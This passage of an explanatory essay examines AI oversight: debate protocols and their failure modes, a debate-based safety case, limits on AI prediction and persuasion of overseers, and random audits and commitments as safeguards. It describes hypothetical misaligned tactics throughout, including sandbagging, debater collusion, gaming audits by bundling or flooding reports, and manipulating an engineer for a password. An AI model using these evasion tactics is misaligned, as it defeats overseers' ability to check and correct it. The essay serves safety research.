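2. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one part and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a question that the human can answer. Along the way, Alice gains points for correctly naming the direction of Bob's errors, and more points for larger errors.

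Alice can't gain much from a flaw without knowing where it is. Suppose there are ten parts, one of them is false, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point.

However, Bob can also defeat some sound arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. An honest Alice is sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion can't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true is less stable than one that needs only most of them. If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the judge will reject the claim. The engineer might therefore turn down a safe change, but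 this problem should not cause the engineer to approve an unsafe one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in a July 2026 revision, after finding an error in the main theorem. Their guarantee holds on average across questions, so the verdict on any particular question can still be wrong. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount their proof allows for grows exponentially with the number of parts.

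Li, Xun and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol that covers each individual question (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026). Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical method, and puts the number at 66. If most of them don't, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a mistake, even if he has no idea which papers she is wrong about. If Alice had put the number at 50, a mistake about a single paper would have overturned the majority, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win outright by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors.

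When a claim rests on three layers of such majorities, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 293 debates catch it 99% of the time. Checking everything would take nearly a million human judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by getting answers to questions.

Counting papers makes sense only if their evidence is independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate may not work for alignment research because existing protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error.

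### When the judge's own answers are wrong

These protocols all end by putting a small question to a human and treating her answer as the truth. If she reliably gets that question wrong, a perfectly played debate will deliver the wrong verdict. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal, suggested a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It has four steps:

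1. Treat the human judges as an oracle, H, which takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness.
2. Assume that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming anything about which ones.
3. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob first picks a set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of the total.
4. Whenever the debate puts a question from that set to the human, Bob may replace her answer with any other.

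Letting a debater overrule the judge can correct the judge's mistakes. Suppose Alice's case for the payment change relies on the engineer's mistaken belief that a certain library always retries failed payments. Bob can include questions about that library in the set and substitute the right answers, and Alice's case fails. Bob might also use this power dishonestly, against a change that really is safe. Alice then needs an argument that doesn't depend on any small group of answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium if and only if some argument for the statement would still hold with a fraction ε of the answers wrong.

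This makes Bob's model of the overseer part of the safeguard, because predicting her errors better lets Bob correct more of them. The set of questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it comes up. Developers could test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't claim more than its share. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

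Irving also raises the more serious problem that "a fraction ε of questions" means little until someone specifies which questions. Suppose the engineer gets 1% of ordinary questions about payment code wrong. That is 100 mistakes in 10,000 questions, and they might all concern what happens when two payments arrive at the same moment. Debaters that have learned to win don't choose questions at random. If half the questions they ask her come from those 100, she will be wrong about half the time, although her error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%. If an argument depends on five of her answers, the chance that all five are right falls from 95% to about 3%.

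Whether Bob's power to replace answers helps here depends on how the company sets the limit:

- If Bob may replace 1% of the answers in debates, Bob can correct only about one in fifty of her mistakes.
- If Bob may claim 1% of ordinary questions, that is enough to cover all 100 of the ones she gets wrong. But Bob could then replace half of her answers in any debate like this one, including debates in which Alice is right.

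The second limit protects better against false approvals if Bob has identified the right 100 questions, but it might force the company to reject a lot of sound work. Developers can see which questions their trained debaters ask, but they may not know what the ordinary questions are. In both cases, the value of ε remains an assumption.

The researcher Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could check that assumption by experiment, since many of the questions people would want judges to answer have no known right answer. Irving replied that in some cases a team with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and comparing these with an ordinary judge's answers gives some idea of ε. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, though he concedes that this option "isn't amazing".

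Neither reply fully answers the question. A better team can reveal the engineer's individual mistakes but not those the team shares with her, and a system that predicts people well could exploit the shared ones too. Tuning ε for usefulness finds the highest error rate the company can guard against while still getting useful work, which may be lower than the judges' actual error rate. If judges are wrong on 3% of questions and useful work stops when ε reaches 2%, the company will choose a value below 2% and have no sign that it is too low.

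Wei Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy, in which Alice and Bob debate whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, and the oracle answers such questions about all programs. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on this program, so Bob could replace all of them, and Alice could then win only by proving the answer without the oracle. Irving's reply didn't address this. The analogy suggests that the protocol suits questions on which many kinds of evidence bear and may be nearly useless for narrow ones.

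Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that the rate of human error isn't fixed, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. A debater that can bring about any of these conditions can raise the judge's error rate during the debate.

### What a company would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched one for UK AISI, for an AI company that uses a system trained by debate in its own research. The system works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset. The company would have to defend four claims:

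- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- At that level of play, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small, known fraction of cases.
- The fraction stays that small in use, because the company keeps judging the system's outputs by debate and retraining it on the results.
- Mistakes at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the debaters hold back during training. A system might never try a winning counterargument, in order to keep people from learning of it. The company would need evidence that this isn't happening, and the sketch describes several ideas for getting that evidence but no established method. One commenter argued that solving this problem completely would be almost as hard as solving the whole problem of aligning AI.

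The second claim requires both a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and sufficiently reliable human answers to the debaters' questions. It also requires a reward model that imitates the human judge well, because human time is expensive and the model would replace her in most debates. UK AISI notes that this model might deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

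To illustrate the fourth claim with invented numbers, suppose the system takes 200 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a research project takes at least ten bad actions in the same run. The average run then has two bad actions, and if they occur independently, fewer than one run in 10,000 will have ten or more. But a system that could coordinate across runs might take no bad actions in nineteen runs and 40 in the twentieth, while keeping its overall rate at 1%. The company resets the data centre to make such coordination harder. The argument applies only where a few mistakes do little damage.

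The sketch concludes that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind. A sceptical commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would explain difficult truths, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. A co-author was also unsure, but replied that narrowing the debate favours honesty, because a debater can lose the whole debate over one manipulative move and can't hide that move among many other claims.

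Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can have other effects on the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually choose among many ways to win. Alice might correctly persuade the engineer that the payment change is safe, using only true examples that also make a rival team look careless. They show in a mathematical model that a debater can slant each statement too slightly to affect the verdict, while the information these slants convey about some other matter builds up from round to round. They propose checking for slants that persist across rounds, which limits this strategy but doesn't rule out others.

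### If the debaters collude

The case for debate assumes that the two systems oppose each other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has an independent test of honesty, so the two could agree on lies that fit together and both collect the reward. In a zero-sum game they can't both gain from this, because any points one receives come from the other.

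That protection covers only the rewards inside the game. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, two equally matched debaters each average zero, so any outside benefit they could share would be worth more to them. Irving and colleagues mention that a debater could hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. Escaping human control might be another shared benefit. Each debater would still have an incentive to expose the plan, because doing so would win the current debate, so collusion would also require coordination.

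Debaters may coordinate more easily if they are copies of one model. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model on both sides, because a debater that is much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent can't refute. But two copies would share whatever goals and blind spots training had given them, and each could predict the other well. A company could make collusion harder by using models from different developers, though it would then have to make sure that they were equally strong. It couldn't rely on the verdicts to reveal collusion, because the debaters could take turns winning.

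## The case that people are too hard to predict and steer

The pessimists and the advocates of debate both accept that an AI system could predict its overseer well. Some sceptics doubt this, and others doubt that a system could do much with such predictions.

### What a predictor can't see

The system has the engineer's past reviews and messages, but no data on how she slept or what mood she is in. Suppose such things decide her verdict on a borderline report, and she would approve it on six days out of ten. Without that data, the system can do no better than predict approval every time, and it will be wrong on four days out of ten, however much computing power it has.

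Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this "irreducible error" in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think trained people are already close to the limit in some areas, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, objects that people's failures to predict the world don't show how random it is. For example, human predictions of protein structure had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The reply also cites early measurements that count against the forecasting claim. In any case, elections are a poor guide to how predictable the engineer is, because they happen only once every few years and she has left a record of two hundred reviews.

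Small errors can also grow. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. After 12 hits, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the disks. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four hits.

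AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds chaotic processes in people at every scale from molecules to societies, although some human behaviour is easy to predict long in advance. A long conversation might likewise amplify errors. If a system predicts each of a person's replies correctly 90% of the time, a script that depends on twenty replies in a row will go to plan only about 12% of the time.

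However, a system that predicts one reply at a time doesn't need to script the conversation in advance, and a wrong guess sets it back one step instead of ruining the whole plan. A commenter on Heninger's *You can't predict a game of pinball* noted that professional players score mostly from the parts of the table where the ball is predictable, so chaos doesn't keep their scores low. Another commenter, discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expected a capable planner to choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

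For the engineer, this means that noise protects her mainly on borderline reports, and not where her errors are systematic.

### Defying a prediction

People also react to predictions about themselves. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives the example of an insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver sees what the insurer expects, drives more carefully, and proves the insurer wrong.

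An insurer could avoid this by keeping the prediction secret. Scriven's more ambitious claim is that, in some situations, nobody can make a correct prediction even in secret. He imagines a chooser who meets three conditions:

1. She chooses rationally between at least two options.
2. She cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she takes. In symbols, u > max ū − min ū, where u is the value to her of making a choice the predictor didn't foresee, and ū is the value of each option if the predictor did foresee it.
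3. She knows what information the predictor has, and she can work out what it implies before she has to choose.

Suppose an overseer has the same information as the predictor and does the opposite of whatever it implies she will do. If it implies that she will approve a report, she will work that out and reject the report, making the prediction false. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all. The predictor can't avoid this by accounting for her defiance and reversing its forecast, because she can work out the reversed forecast too.

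Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in this proof, that she and the predictor can both finish their calculations. They saw no reason to believe it. To predict her, the predictor has to work through her reasoning, which includes her attempt to work through the predictor's, so the more calculation one of them does, the more the other needs. If the predictor finishes and she doesn't, she never learns the prediction and it comes true. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess. So for any predictor there may be someone who can evade it, but it doesn't follow that some person can evade every predictor.

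Defiance therefore helps only people who know the prediction, and the engineer would struggle to calculate it. The system works faster than she does, she has a deadline, and she may not know what data it holds about her. Scriven's answer was that a predictor who acts on its forecasts tends to reveal them, and the other side can then improve its guesses or start choosing at random. It follows, he argued, that a predictor with good secret information should save it until it stands to gain a great deal. A system that followed this advice would not exploit the engineer's weaknesses on ordinary reports, so her record on those would look excellent even if the system could exploit her weaknesses when it had more to gain.

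The reviewer can infer one prediction without any calculation. A system that optimizes for approval will send the report it predicts she will approve, so when a report arrives, she knows what the system predicted. But to defy that prediction, she would have to reject every report, including the sound ones. She could decide by coin toss instead, which would make her decisions unpredictable but wouldn't make her any better at reviewing code. Scriven's proof covers only people who would rather surprise the predictor than get their preferred result, so it doesn't cover a good reviewer, who wants the right verdict.

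### Forecasts that survive the reaction

A forecast may come true even if people know about it and react to it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) examines public forecasts about groups.

Suppose 80% of a city's commuters would normally drive over a bridge, and the city starts to publish a forecast each morning. Some people stay away if they expect a crowd. If the city announces a share P, the share who turn up is

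R(P) = 0.9 − 0.5P

If the city announces that 80% of them will come to the bridge, only 50% do. If it corrects its forecast to 50%, 65% come. But if it announces 60%, then 60% come, and the forecast is correct. People had thought that correct public forecasts might be impossible, because the forecaster seemed bound to stay one step behind.

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one such forecast exists whenever R is continuous and stays within fixed limits. If the forecast is a single percentage, you can see why on a graph. The curve R(P) starts at or above 0% on the left and ends at or below 100% on the right, so it must somewhere meet the diagonal line where the result equals the forecast. The forecaster doesn't have to find that point by repeated correction. *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) was their reply to a philosopher who had thought the proof required the corrections to converge.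 If commuters reacted more strongly, with R(P) = 1.5 − 1.5P, each correction would land further from 60% than the last, but 60% would still be right.

The theorem has limits. Scriven pointed out that voters' response to a forecast may jump. Suppose a candidate gets 52% of the vote if the forecast has him losing, but 47% if it has him winning, because some supporters then feel free to vote for others. No announcement of his share can be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The forecaster must also know R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster may never learn this.

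These results are compatible with Scriven's. A single defiant person's response jumps between two options, because she rejects if told "approve" and approves if told "reject". Scriven extends his argument to forecasts of how often someone will do a thing. His defier responds to a forecast of r% by doing it (100 − r)% of the time, which falsifies every forecast except 50%.

Telling a company's two hundred reviewers what the system expects might therefore change very little, and it could even make matters worse. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do from people who do the same. When people do the same, a forecast can come true because everyone believes it, as in a bank run. If reviewers tend to follow their colleagues, announcing that most of them will approve a report may cause them to approve it.

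### Knowing that nothing will work

A system may predict someone perfectly and learn only that it can't move them. What a perfect prediction adds is the difference between the best available message and an average one:

gain = max P(yes | message) − average P(yes | message)

In the earlier example, 3 of 300 flawed drafts would get past the engineer. A draft chosen at random has a 1% chance of passing, but a perfect predictor could choose one that is certain to pass, a gain of 99 percentage points. Suppose the system instead tries to get her to hand over the master password to the payment database. If an average request has a 0.1% chance of working and the best has a 0.2% chance, perfect prediction adds 0.1 percentage points.

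Roughly this objection came up when trevor1 suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that a superintelligence could find 50 to 200 words that would convince more than 30% of people to care about wild animals. One commenter was sure that an AI could talk them into buying a $50 product, but could not imagine it persuading them to attack someone they loved. The commenter granted that it might work on highly suggestible people.

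That concession matters because an adversarial system may be able to choose whom to approach. If one person in a thousand would agree to a request, a system that asks a thousand people at random has a 63% chance of at least one success. If it could predict who would agree, it would need to ask far fewer people. It could also ask for something smaller than the password, such as temporary access to one table.

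But the system also needs the people who refuse not to report it. Suppose it asks people one at a time until somebody agrees or somebody reports the request. If one in ten of those who refuse would report it, the system's chance of success falls to about 1%. If only one in a thousand would, the chance is about 50%. The system can use its predictions to avoid people who are likely to report it, but the company can limit that choice by requiring all requests for access to go to the same three people.

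### Is there much room above human persuaders?

People have been persuading each other, and learning to resist persuasion, for as long as they have had language. Skill at persuasion probably helped them find allies and mates in a way that skill at algebra did not. Evolution may therefore have brought human persuasion close to its limit while leaving much more room for improvement in mathematics. If so, we can infer little from AI's achievements in mathematics about how persuasive it will become.

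Another commenter in trevor1's discussion observed that millions of people already compete to write the most influential short messages they can, so a new message has trouble standing out. Trevor1 accepted that this did much to refute the original suggestion. Societies also adapt. People who hear about a new kind of fraud warn their friends, whereas a software flaw works on every copy until someone fixes it.

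Narayanan and Kapoor add that the hard part of persuasion is getting people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at this, and they criticise a set of tests in which the most a person stood to lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. *AI is not normal technology* disputes the prediction, again citing measurements. Even if the prediction is right, it offers the engineer limited reassurance, because approving a flawed report doesn't feel like acting against her interests. She doesn't know about the flaw, and approving the report lets her go home.

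The evolutionary argument is also about a person who talks to a few others at a time. One salesman does well with anxious customers and another with vain ones, and neither can imitate the other. If ten persuaders could each win over a different 5% of the population, a system that could imitate all ten and knew which to use on whom would reach 50% without having to outdo any of them at what they do best. People also can't easily warn each other about an approach when everyone hears a different one.

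A system might not need to be much better than people at persuasion to change outcomes. Suppose a good human canvasser wins over 3% of the undecided voters they talk to, and an AI wins over 4%. Over a million conversations, the AI gains 10,000 more votes, which could decide a close election. Or suppose a company's reviewers see 5,000 flawed reports a year, and their error rate rises from 1% to 2%. They approve 50 more flawed reports, and no single reviewer is likely to notice. A small advantage is useful when the effects of many decisions add up, or when the system needs only one of many decisions to go its way. It helps much less when the system has to persuade one particular person whose refusal is final.

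### The comparison with expert advisers

Politicians already depend on technical advisers who know more than they do and have their own agendas. These advisers often exaggerate threats from their own field or lean towards one party. They have a good deal of influence, but they don't rule the people they advise, and democracies have survived them. In a comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* (2026), a sceptic expected AI systems to end up in a similar position.

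The post's author replied that human advisers have had trouble reaching many decision-makers at once, and that the politicians still did most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI might be both adviser and executive assistant, summarising the documents and conversations a politician would otherwise use to check its advice. The author imagines an AI that wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. It has been right before, including about an infrastructure bill whose dismissal cost the state $40 million, so the politician has no special reason to doubt it now. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, it supplies the weakest arguments available. The author assumes the worst about the AI's motives and the lack of precautions, but the AI doesn't need unusual eloquence to persuade the politician.

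The sceptic accepted much of this but answered that the danger was now people deferring to a system because it was competent, not because it had persuaded them, especially once they could not follow events without it. The adviser comparison is reassuring only while the person in charge can still judge the advice. If the engineer can understand the payment code only through the system's own summary, the system's limited power to persuade won't protect her, because it no longer has to persuade her.

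## The case for safeguards that hold even when every response is predicted

The sceptics' reassurance depends on how well an AI system can predict and steer people, which could change with the next model. A company could instead plan for the worst case, in which the system knows the engineer's habits, the review rules and every planned countermeasure, and rely only on safeguards that would still work in that case.

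### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long assumed that their enemies know how their ciphers work. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an article for a French military journal, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the method must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the method he meant the tables, dictionaries and machines, but not the key, which the correspondents agree on and can change. He required this because an army has to give the equipment to many people, and any battle they fight in could expose it.

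The mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He assumed the enemy knows every way the sender might encipher a message and how likely the sender is to use each one, but not which one the sender picked. Shannon called this "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because an enemy will eventually find out any method. He added that a cipher with only one possible key gives no secrecy, since the enemy can then read the message as easily as the recipient can.

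If a review works only because the system hasn't noticed that the engineer reads the appendix first, it stops working once the system notices. To follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the company needs to base the review on something the system can't learn by studying people. One candidate is an event that hasn't happened yet when the system acts.

### Odds that are safe to reveal

The game of matching pennies shows how this could work. The company and the system each choose heads or tails and reveal their choices together. The system wins a point if they match and loses one if they differ. Suppose the company chooses heads with probability h, and the system knows h. The system's average winnings per round are:

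- if it chooses heads: h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1
- if it chooses tails: (1 − h) − h = 1 − 2h

If h is 0.6, the system can choose heads every time and win an average of 0.2 points a round. If h is 0.5, both formulas give zero, and the system can only break even on average. A perfect model of everyone at the company wouldn't change that, as long as the company chooses by tossing a coin. To do better, the system would have to see the coin before choosing, and then it would win every round.

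John von Neumann proved a general version in 1928. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states it for any two-player game with finitely many strategies in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The highest average result one player can guarantee equals the lowest average result the other can hold them to, and each player can achieve it by choosing among their strategies with the right odds. A player who uses those odds can announce them without losing anything.

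The result that the theorem guarantees may be poor. In a game that favours the system, the company could play the best possible odds and still lose most of the time, although the system couldn't do even better by studying the company.

Randomness also spares the company from having to outguess the system. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (2015) that a player can easily randomise their own moves but may find it arbitrarily hard to recognise that an opponent's moves aren't random.

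### A random audit

Suppose someone at the company rolls a ten-sided die after the system submits each report. If it lands on 1, engineers check the report against ground truth, meaning facts they can establish without relying on the system or on anyone's opinion of its report. They install the payment change on an isolated copy of the software, run a month of old payments through it, and see where the money goes. Because the roll comes after the report, the system can't know when it submits a report whether the engineers will check it, however well it predicts the overseer.

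If a check always exposes a violation, each violation has a 90% chance of escaping. The chance that 20 violations all escape is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the audit catches at least one of them about 88% of the time. Seven violations are enough to make a catch more likely than not. In the earlier example, a system got a flawed report past the engineer 45% of the time by writing 300 drafts and picking one that suited her. Choosing among drafts doesn't help here, because the wording affects neither the die nor where the money goes.

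A system that needs only one violation has much better odds of avoiding detection, because the audit will miss it nine times in ten. If that violation sends the customer database to a stranger, the audit may come too late even when it catches the violation.

Audits can also make violations unprofitable. Let p be the audit rate, L what the system loses if the audit catches a violation, and g what it gains otherwise. If an honest report counts as zero, a violation is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average. That is negative, and so a violation doesn't pay, when

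pL > (1 − p)g

At an audit rate of 10%, the loss must be more than nine times the gain. The number nine has a simple meaning: a system that kept committing violations until the audit caught one would get away with nine on average before it lost L. Rarer audits need much larger losses:

| Audit rate | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 20% | more than 4 |
| 10% | more than 9 |
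| 5% | more than 19 |
| 1% | more than 99 |

The company can rearrange the condition to find the audit rate it needs, p > g/(g + L). If the largest loss it can impose on the system is 100 points, auditing about 1% of reports deters a shortcut worth 1 point. A violation worth 100 points requires an audit rate above 50%, and one worth 10,000 points requires about 99%. The company should therefore check every one of the most dangerous outputs before it takes effect.

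Checking beforehand matters because the formula assumes that catching the system cancels its gain. If the harm is irreversible and the system keeps what it gained, the condition becomes pL > g. No audit after the fact can meet this condition when g is larger than L, because p cannot exceed 1. A system that escaped the company's control might also avoid the loss.

It isn't obvious what an AI system has to lose. One that plans ahead might act to keep its permissions, but the threat of losing them may do little to deter it if the company is about to replace it anyway. During training, L can be a negative reward. When the condition holds, violations receive less reward on average than honest reports, so training should discourage them even in a system that has no intentions and no knowledge of the audit. If audits are rare, though, training may need many examples before this difference has much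 effect.

### Why the engineer shouldn't choose which reports to audit

The company might skip the die and ask the engineer to choose about one report in ten at random to check. People are bad at choosing at random, as Shannon showed in the 1950s with a machine that played matching pennies against his colleagues at Bell Labs.

Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the inventor's description of how the machine worked. It recorded whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between, which gives eight possible situations. For each situation, it stored whether the player had then repeated their choice or switched. If the player had done the same thing the last two times in that situation, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it played at random. With only 16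 bits of memory, the machine beat everyone who played it, according to a South China Morning Post book review.

Shannon's memo, quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, contrasts von Neumann's mathematical treatment of the game with the psychological one in Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter". Shannon thought his machine was closer to Poe's method because it tried to predict its opponent's moves. An opponent who tossed a coin each round would have broken even with it.

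Such a machine does better when it looks for longer patterns and has more data. In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020), Breazu, Volovici and colleagues recreated in software Shannon's machine and the more complicated one by David Hagelbarger that had inspired it. Shannon's won by an average of 56 to 44 over ten games of 100 rounds, though after 50 rounds its lead was only about 27 to 23. Their own program, which looked for longer repeated patterns, then beat Shannon's 57 to 43.

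Predicting people's attempts at randomness doesn't require a record of the particular person. In *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior*, Poundstone describes a 1937 American radio series that asked listeners to try to receive random sequences by telepathy. The psychologist Louis Goodfellow, who helped run the tests, realised he could predict the audience's guesses. When he asked people to make up five coin tosses, 78% began with heads. Listeners guessed heads, heads, tails, heads, tails almost thirty times as often as five tails in a row, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either sequence.

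The engineer probably shares this dislike of repetition. Suppose she checks 10% of reports overall but only 2% of those that immediately follow a checked one. If the system can tell which reports she has checked, it can send each of its 20 violations right after one of them. Her chance of catching at least one violation then falls from 88% to 33%, while the audit rate in her records stays at 10%.

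People can behave more randomly under some conditions. Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021), in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation*, had students play rock-paper-scissors against a program that exploited patterns in their choices. They measured randomness by how much a computer could compress each sequence, since repeated patterns make a sequence easier to compress. By this measure, the students' sequences during the game were statistically indistinguishable from computer-generated ones. Telling students that they had to be random to win didn't make their sequences any more random, and the improvement from playing didn't last after the game.

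The opponent's behaviour may be what helps. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) analysed 108 matches among nine people and found that players' moves tended to become more varied after an opponent countered their most frequent recent move. The engineer gets no such feedback, because nobody tells her after each choice whether the system had predicted it. Her position is more like the students' after their game had ended.

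Rolling a die is an inexpensive way to avoid the problem. Software that generates random numbers may be a worse choice, because its output often follows from a starting value that the system might be able to read. The company should also roll separately for each report instead of drawing up a monthly schedule, which someone would have to store. Similarly, Shannon proved that perfect secrecy for a continuing stream of messages requires new key material at least as fast as the messages arrive. An enemy can typically solve a simple substitution cipher, which reuses one key, after about 30 letters. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget he also required a key that its users could change.

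### A refusal that no message can alter

A 10% audit offers little protection against a single request that can't be undone once granted, such as one for the master password to the payment database. For these requests, the company could use commitment, which means giving up some of its choices in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by doing this if the other side knows about it.

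Suppose getting the password is worth 1,000 points to the system, and each attempt loses it 5 points, including the risk that the engineer reports it. If a is the chance of success, an attempt is worth 1,000a − 5, so the system should try whenever a exceeds 0.5%. Now suppose the company stores the password where the engineer can't reach it. The true value of a is then zero, whatever message the system sends her. A system that predicts her poorly may still estimate a at 2% and try, but one that predicts her perfectly would calculate that any attempt only loses 5 points.

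The company therefore wants the system to predict this refusal correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge likewise did best when the prosecutor believed she would acquit without proof. Commitment can also work on a system that doesn't plan, because training won't reinforce requests that never succeed.

The engineer could benefit from losing even a power she would have used wisely. Ribbonfarm's *Cooperative Ignorance* (2015) gives the example of a dinner invitation from a dull colleague. You can accept and suffer through it, or decline and feel guilty, but you can't go back to not having been invited. Similarly, an engineer who would always refuse to hand over the password still has to read the system's requests for it and worry about its warnings of an outage. If she can't hand it over, the system has no reason to send her those requests or warnings.

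Secrecy would spoil this safeguard. Unlike Bostrom's hidden tripwires, a commitment deters only a system that knows about it.

### Who can change the rule

People have to interpret and apply any rule. Suppose the company requires a full test of every change to payment code. Someone has to decide whether a new currency-conversion library counts as payment code, and the system may be able to describe the library in a way that steers that decision. Someone also has to read the die, and might agree to roll again if the result calls for a check that would delay an urgent launch.

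The company can also repeal the rule. A system that can't get the password from the engineer might spend months showing her managers how much business they lose because of the restriction, and its figures might be right. Winning repeal this way should be harder than getting a bad report past one tired reviewer, especially if repeal takes several people and a long wait. But repeal is still a human decision that the system can try to predict and influence, so the pessimist's argument applies to it. The company has moved the judgement from the engineer to a process in which people can make it less often and with more care.

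### Facts within the system's reach

The system may also control the facts that the rule depends on. If the company audits one report in ten, the system can put all 20 violations into a single report, which cuts the chance of catching any of them from 88% to 10%. It can also send more reports. If the engineers have time for 50 audits a month, they can check 10% of the usual 500 reports but only 1% of 5,000, and the chance of catching any of 20 violations in separate reports falls to 18%.

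A limit on the number of reports would prevent the second tactic. The company could counter the first by basing the audit rate on how much money a report affects, but it would have to get that amount from a source the system can't edit. A rule that changes can go live only if they pass their tests has the same weakness if the system writes the tests.

### Audits without an answer key

Engineers can audit payment code by checking whether the money arrives, but they have no comparable check for whether a new AI model will be safe after its release. Auditors can only give a second, more careful opinion on that question, and the system may be able to predict them as well.

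Mistaken auditors change the deterrence condition. Let d be the chance that an audit condemns a dishonest report, and f the chance that it wrongly condemns an honest one. An honest report now costs the system pfL on average, so a violation fails to pay when

p(d − f)L > (1 − pd)g

With an audit rate of 10%, auditors who condemn 90% of dishonest reports and 10% of honest ones can still deter violations, as long as the penalty is more than about 11 times the gain. But suppose the system learns to choose flaws that these auditors find only 10% of the time. Then no penalty is large enough, because it falls on honest and dishonest reports equally often. This is the most serious weakness of random audits, because people most need help with oversight on questions that have no answer key.

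### The price of refusing everyone

Fixed rules also block good requests. Suppose AI systems request one kind of access 1,000 times a year, and 10 of those requests are malicious. Refusing them all is better than granting them all only if a malicious request does, on average, more than 99 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. That is plausible for the master password, which hardly anyone needs, but not for permission to read an error log.

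A blanket refusal is harder to justify when the engineer can judge each request herself. If she would grant every legitimate request and stop nine of the ten malicious ones, the rule prevents only one more bad outcome a year and blocks 990 good ones. To justify the rule, the harm from a bad outcome would have to be more than 990 times the benefit of a good one. But she may stop fewer than nine if the system can make a malicious request look legitimate to her. If it could get all ten past her, the harm would only have to be more than 99 times the benefit. The better the system predicts her, the more kinds of request the company should refuse by rule, and the more legitimate work it will have to give up.

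## How well do AI systems predict people?

How much legitimate work the company has to give up depends on how well AI systems predict people. Researchers have measured this more thoroughly for crowds than for individuals.

### Crowds

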